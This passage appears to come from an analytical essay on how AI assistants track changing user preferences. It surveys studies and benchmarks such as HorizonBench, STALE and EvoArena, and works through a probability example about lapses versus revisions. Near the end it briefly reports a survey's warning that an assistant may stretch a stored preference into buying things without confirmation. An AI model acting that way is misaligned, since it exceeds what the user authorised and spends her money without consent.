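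Information gain doesn't measure whether the answer will change what the assistant does. If the next early invitation is for the same week, the assistant should decline it whatever the answer, so the more informative question has no immediate use. Under the cost-benefit formula, the assistant would wait to ask it until the answer could affect a decision. Mirsky and colleagues also try to ask as few questions as possible, because interrupting students can disrupt their learning.

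Their method starts with a plan library, so it always has a list of possible plans to ask about. The models in ATRBench had no such list and little behavior to build one from. With a real user, an assistant might be able to combine the two approaches. Suppose the user has turned down two concerts and asked a restaurant for a quiet table. She may dislike crowds, be saving money or want to be home early. If these are about equally likely, asking "Should I turn down crowded events for you?" has roughly a one in three chance of finding her rule, compared with one in ten for the questions in ATRBench.

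## Preferences that change after life events

An assistant that has learned a user's rule by watching or asking her also has to decide how long to rely on it. General user models give a statement less weight as it ages, but a user may keep her mornings free for ten uneventful years or stop the week she changes jobs.

### What 160 people reported over 13 weeks

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often events change people's preferences. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about once every two weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, daily rhythms, risk and planning on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then listed and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience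 had happened and rated those six preferences again. The study collected 83,024 ratings.

The researchers had all six ratings from before and after for 470 events that took place or were under way. They counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the events changed preferences, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The share depends heavily on how far a rating has to move to count.

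| Smallest move that counts | Events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings that moved in those events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

Most preferences did not move far, even when the participant expected an event to affect them. At the three-point threshold, 17.5% of the events moved an average of 2.6 of their six ratings, or about 8% of all the ratings tied to these events. The true share of large moves is somewhat higher, because the count leaves out events that moved only one rating or all six. An assistant that discarded every related preference after each event would mostly discard preferences that still held.

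### Changes that may not be changes

Ratings can also change without a lasting change in preference. For example, someone in a hurry may answer 6 in one survey and 3 in the next. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points or more for no lasting reason, about 17.8% of events would meet the researchers' criterion without any real change in preference. In a typical qualifying event, 2.2 ratings would then move that much, compared with the 2.6 observed, so the ratings moved together more than independent noise would explain. This may be because events change related preferences at the same time, or because some participants answered carelessly throughout.

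Anticipation could have a similar effect. A woman with tickets to a music festival may rate crowds and loud music higher than usual before the event, then return to her normal opinion afterward.

Comparing these ratings with ratings from periods without an event would help show whether the event caused the changes. The data make this possible, because some planned events never happened and participants rated the 52 general preferences in every survey. If the six ratings changed just as often when someone cancelled the trip, the trip could not be the cause. But Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their estimate and do not report how much ratings varied without an event.

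They also don't report whether concrete preferences, such as those about food, changed more than value-based ones, such as those about risk or work style. That comparison would help in inferring policies, because a preference about risk is closer to what Bratman calls a self-governing policy than a taste for spicy food is.

Participants also predicted their own future ratings. People tend to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will, which economists call "projection bias". The predictions could test for this bias, although the paper gives no results. If the bias is strong, a user who says she will always want her mornings free may be wrong about what she will want next year. Still, a policy is partly a decision, so she may keep her mornings free even if early meetings bother her less by then.

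The sample is unusual. Nearly all the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The published estimate also covers only two weeks after each rating, so it doesn't show how many of the changes lasted.

A change in someone's rating doesn't necessarily mean that their policies or behavior have changed. Someone whose rating of crowds falls from 6 to 3 may not have adopted a rule against crowded events, and may go to just as many. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) shows how researchers can link ratings to behavior. It compares people in parts of Italy shaken by an earthquake with people elsewhere, and finds that stated patience fell across the whole affected group. It then tracks saving and consumption from 2002 to 2016, on the reasoning that a lasting change in patience should lead to a lasting change in behavior.

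*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) sorts trends in a million records of what real users engaged with online. About 13% of the trends were fading interests, 1% were short spikes, and the other 86% were steady or growing. But records of behavior are limited because people can engage with something every day without intending to, as a guest might keep eating potato chips.

### The user who becomes a chief executive

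A benchmark, also called HorizonBench, tests whether language models notice that a preference has changed. It contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an assistant, about as long as a 400-page book. Two settings in the simulation come from the human study. A life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and each change is large.

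One user likes to discuss philosophy in the Socratic style, through questions. Her history and the test go as follows:

1. In an early conversation, she shows that she likes this style.
2. She becomes a chief executive, and the simulation changes her preference to direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference.
3. In later conversations, she may or may not show what she now prefers.
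4. She asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has to choose among five replies, one of which is direct and one Socratic. The other three fit neither her old preference nor her new one.

One of the wrong options is the outdated preference, so the researchers can tell when a model may be relying on it. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the four wrong options, a quarter would match the old preference. All 25 models in the main test chose it more often than that, in an average of 29.2% of their wrong answers. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly.

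The effect is fairly small. On average, models answered 25.1% of questions correctly when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it had not, so they were also bad at applying preferences that still held. The size of the effect varied with the language model that wrote the conversations. The outdated preference accounted for 38.2% of wrong answers when OpenAI's o3 wrote them, 25.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 24.6% when Gemini 3 Flash did. For Claude and Gemini, which supplied three-quarters of the questions, this measure shows little or no bias toward the old preference. However, accuracy was slightly lower on changed preferences with all three.

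Repeating the new preference did not reliably make the models more accurate. In about two-thirds of the histories, the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one, but in two of the three sets of conversations the models were less accurate on those histories.

The human study set only the frequency and size of changes, so a language model decided what each event would change and in which direction. Li and colleagues checked whether people would draw the same conclusions. For 60 questions, three people read the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose among five possible current preferences. The majority chose the intended preference on 86.7% of the questions. This makes the test fair, because its answers are what most people would guess, but it isn't evidence that real people's preferences change in these ways, for example that people who become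 chief executives come to like Socratic discussion less.

The preference has also changed in 59% of the benchmark's questions, whereas the human study suggests that an event leaves most related preferences roughly where they were. A model trained to do well on such questions might discard real users' old preferences too readily. The simulation in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) partly guards against this, because about a tenth of its simulated users never change and some changes are so subtle that the old preference remains valid.

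### Why some models score worse than chance

Ten of the 25 models, including GPT-5 at 13.5%, scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. Only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates passed. If the five models had guessed at random and independently, about 33% would have passed, so they must often have been able to tell the right reply from the immediate conversation.

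The filter therefore removes questions where the best-sounding reply is correct and keeps many where it is wrong. A model that ignores the history and picks the best-sounding reply will do worse than chance on the remaining questions, whether or not the preference has changed.

When the researchers kept the questions that at least three of the five models had got wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. Neither score is an estimate of how often it would understand a real user. The comparisons between kinds of error are more informative. The outdated preference was still the most common wrong answer under this looser filter, accounting for 54.3% of errors on average.

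### Telling the model outright

The researchers tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on a separate sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. These two models' scores are not comparable with those of the 25 models tested on the full set.

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
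| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history to a few relevant conversations did not help, so finding the evidence was not the models' main difficulty. Adding one sentence, in which the user stated that her preference had changed and gave the new one, raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Adding an unrelated sentence instead, about clearing out an email inbox, made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra but raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini 4 Argon's improvement may have had nothing to do with the information about the preference. With the change stated, GPT-6 Astra still chose the outdated preference on about a quarter of the questions.

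The models scored lower, at 21.5% and 42.0%, when they first summarized the relevant conversations and then answered from their notes. They had been instructed to record any changed preference and the reason for it. A summary written before the question is known may omit details needed to answer it.

### A broken leg and a new apartment

HorizonBench requires a model to work out the new preference, but sometimes a model only needs to notice that an old fact no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning this week's commute should not suggest a bicycle.

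The benchmark has 400 such cases, with three questions about each. In some cases, the later remark concerns the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others, it concerns a different fact that affects the first, as with the broken leg. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate existing system tested.

| Question to the model | Same fact | Different fact |
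|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bicycle maintenance plan? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The model scored 55.2% overall. It usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but went along with the fact when a request assumed it was still true. This could easily happen with a calendar assistant, because users base requests on their own old rules. If a colleague writes "I know you don't do mornings, so how about three?", the assistant should not take that as confirmation that the rule still holds.

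Chao and colleagues built a memory system that checks related memories whenever new information arrives and marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two questions. On the third question, which is closest to ordinary use, it scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system also relies on a predefined list of the kinds of facts that can change.

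Some of the intended conclusions go further than the evidence. In one case, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. Similarly, a broken leg may only interrupt a user's cycling routine, because the leg will heal and the user may intend to start again in the spring. Each case contains only one change, so the benchmark can't test whether an assistant would go back to assuming that the user cycles after the leg heals.

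*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes longer sequences of changes. In one, a user likes intense hiking, avoids it after an injury and comes to prefer light trail walks after recovering. An assistant that replaced "likes intense hiking" with "avoids hiking" would lose the earlier preference and the reason for the change. The paper's method, EvoMem, records each revision with the old entry, the new entry, the reason and the evidence.

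The record was tested on 505 four-option questions about ten invented users. Adding it raised average accuracy across eight models only from 47.3% to 49.0%. It helped most with questions about how a preference had developed over time. It did not help when two preferences conflicted and the model had to decide which took priority. Accuracy on those questions was 29.5% without the record and 28.6% with it, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

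Xu and colleagues also report how often a model answered every question about a chain of related preferences correctly. That rate rose from 40.0% to 43.2%. But the 505 questions form 313 chains, so at least 121 chains have only one question. The rate is therefore a weaker measure of how well a model tracks a long series of changes than it might seem.

### Lapse, exception or revision

In HorizonBench and *STALE*, the simulated user's circumstances or preferences have changed. With a real user, the assistant first has to find out whether they have. Suppose the woman who takes no meetings before ten becomes a chief executive herself, and then accepts a nine o'clock meeting with her board. At least four explanations are possible.

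| Explanation | Her policy now | What to do with the next early invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse: she gave in to pressure and wishes she had not | The same | Decline it |
| Exception: she makes room for the board | The same, except for the board | Decline it unless it comes from the board |
| Suspension: she accepts early meetings during the handover | On hold | Accept it until the handover ends |
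| Revision: she no longer minds early meetings | None | Treat it like any other invitation |

*VehicleMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in cars, makes part of this distinction by separating preferences that apply only under a condition, such as driving at night or with a child in the car, from those that newer preferences have replaced. To learn that a preference depends on a condition, an assistant has to see what happens when the condition is absent.

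The following calculation shows why, leaving suspension aside. Suppose that after the promotion she has dropped her rule with probability 0.15, keeps it with an exception for the board with probability 0.15, and keeps it without exceptions with probability 0.70. If she has dropped it, she accepts any early meeting with probability 0.6. If she makes an exception for the board, she accepts its early meetings with probability 0.95. In all other cases, she accepts an early meeting only in a lapse, with probability 0.05.

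| Evidence | Rule dropped | Exception for the board | Rule kept, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Accepts one early board meeting | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Accepts three early board meetings | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Then accepts an early meeting with a colleague | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Or declines an early meeting with a colleague | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

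Three acceptances in a row make a revised policy less likely here than one acceptance did, because they fit an exception for the board even better. The person's response to a single invitation from someone outside the board would be far more informative. Similarly, the assistant would have to wait until the handover is over to tell whether the policy was suspended or revised.

When someone who keeps her mornings free accepts a morning meeting, her calendar may not show whether she lapsed or made an exception. The difference is how she views having accepted. If it was a lapse, her view may show in the regret, excuses or repairs that often follow a broken intention. If it was an exception, she has nothing to repair and can be expected to make it again whenever the same condition arises. An explanation given in advance, such as "the board can have my mornings", also suggests an exception.

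Many memory systems only compare recent behavior with older behavior. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025), for example, compares a short-term average of a user's preferences with a long-term one and treats a large enough difference as a change. This can detect that something is different this month, but a temporary run of board meetings could produce the same difference as a real change in the user's preferences.

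How quickly the assistant should change its mind depends on which kind of departure is more common. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an assistant that updates its memory after the first correction makes at most one mistake per change of preference, provided that the user's requests are unambiguous and the feedback reveals the right action. But the proof assumes that a correction after a change reflects the user's new preference. If the user only made an exception, the assistant is wrong twice, once when she makes it and again when it applies the exception to the next case. An assistant that waits for two departures in a row makes one mistake per isolated exception and two per revision. With *r* revisions and *e* isolated exceptions, the totals are

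updating at once: *r* + 2*e*

waiting for a second departure: 2*r* + *e*.

Updating at once is therefore better only if revisions outnumber isolated exceptions. For a long-standing policy, exceptions seem more common, which favors waiting, as the Nest does after its first week. Waiting can also fail, since two visits from the same guest look like a trend.

Continued refusals aren't conclusive evidence that a policy still holds either, since a person may keep refusing out of habit. If an assistant declines early invitations for a user, she may never notice that it is still following a rule she has dropped.

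*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, warns of another kind of change, in which a stored preference gradually comes to cover more than the user intended. For example, an assistant can come to treat a liking for fast checkout as permission to buy things without confirmation. The survey says that no current preference benchmark rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply a preference it once held, but the second question in *STALE* does almost exactly that. Neither *STALE* nor HorizonBench includes a user who breaks a rule she still holds, so neither would penalize an assistant that mistook every lapse for a change to the rule.

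A life event is a natural time for an assistant to ask a user whether her preferences have changed, for instance "Now that you're running the company, should I still decline meetings before ten?" Her answer would supply the kind of statement that helped the models most in HorizonBench. If the results of the human study apply here, a question covering several related preferences would uncover a cluster of large changes after roughly one event in six, and often nothing would need updating. Her answer in the first week may reflect the rush of the new job. If she gives the same answer two months later, the assistant has much better reason to treat it as her policy.
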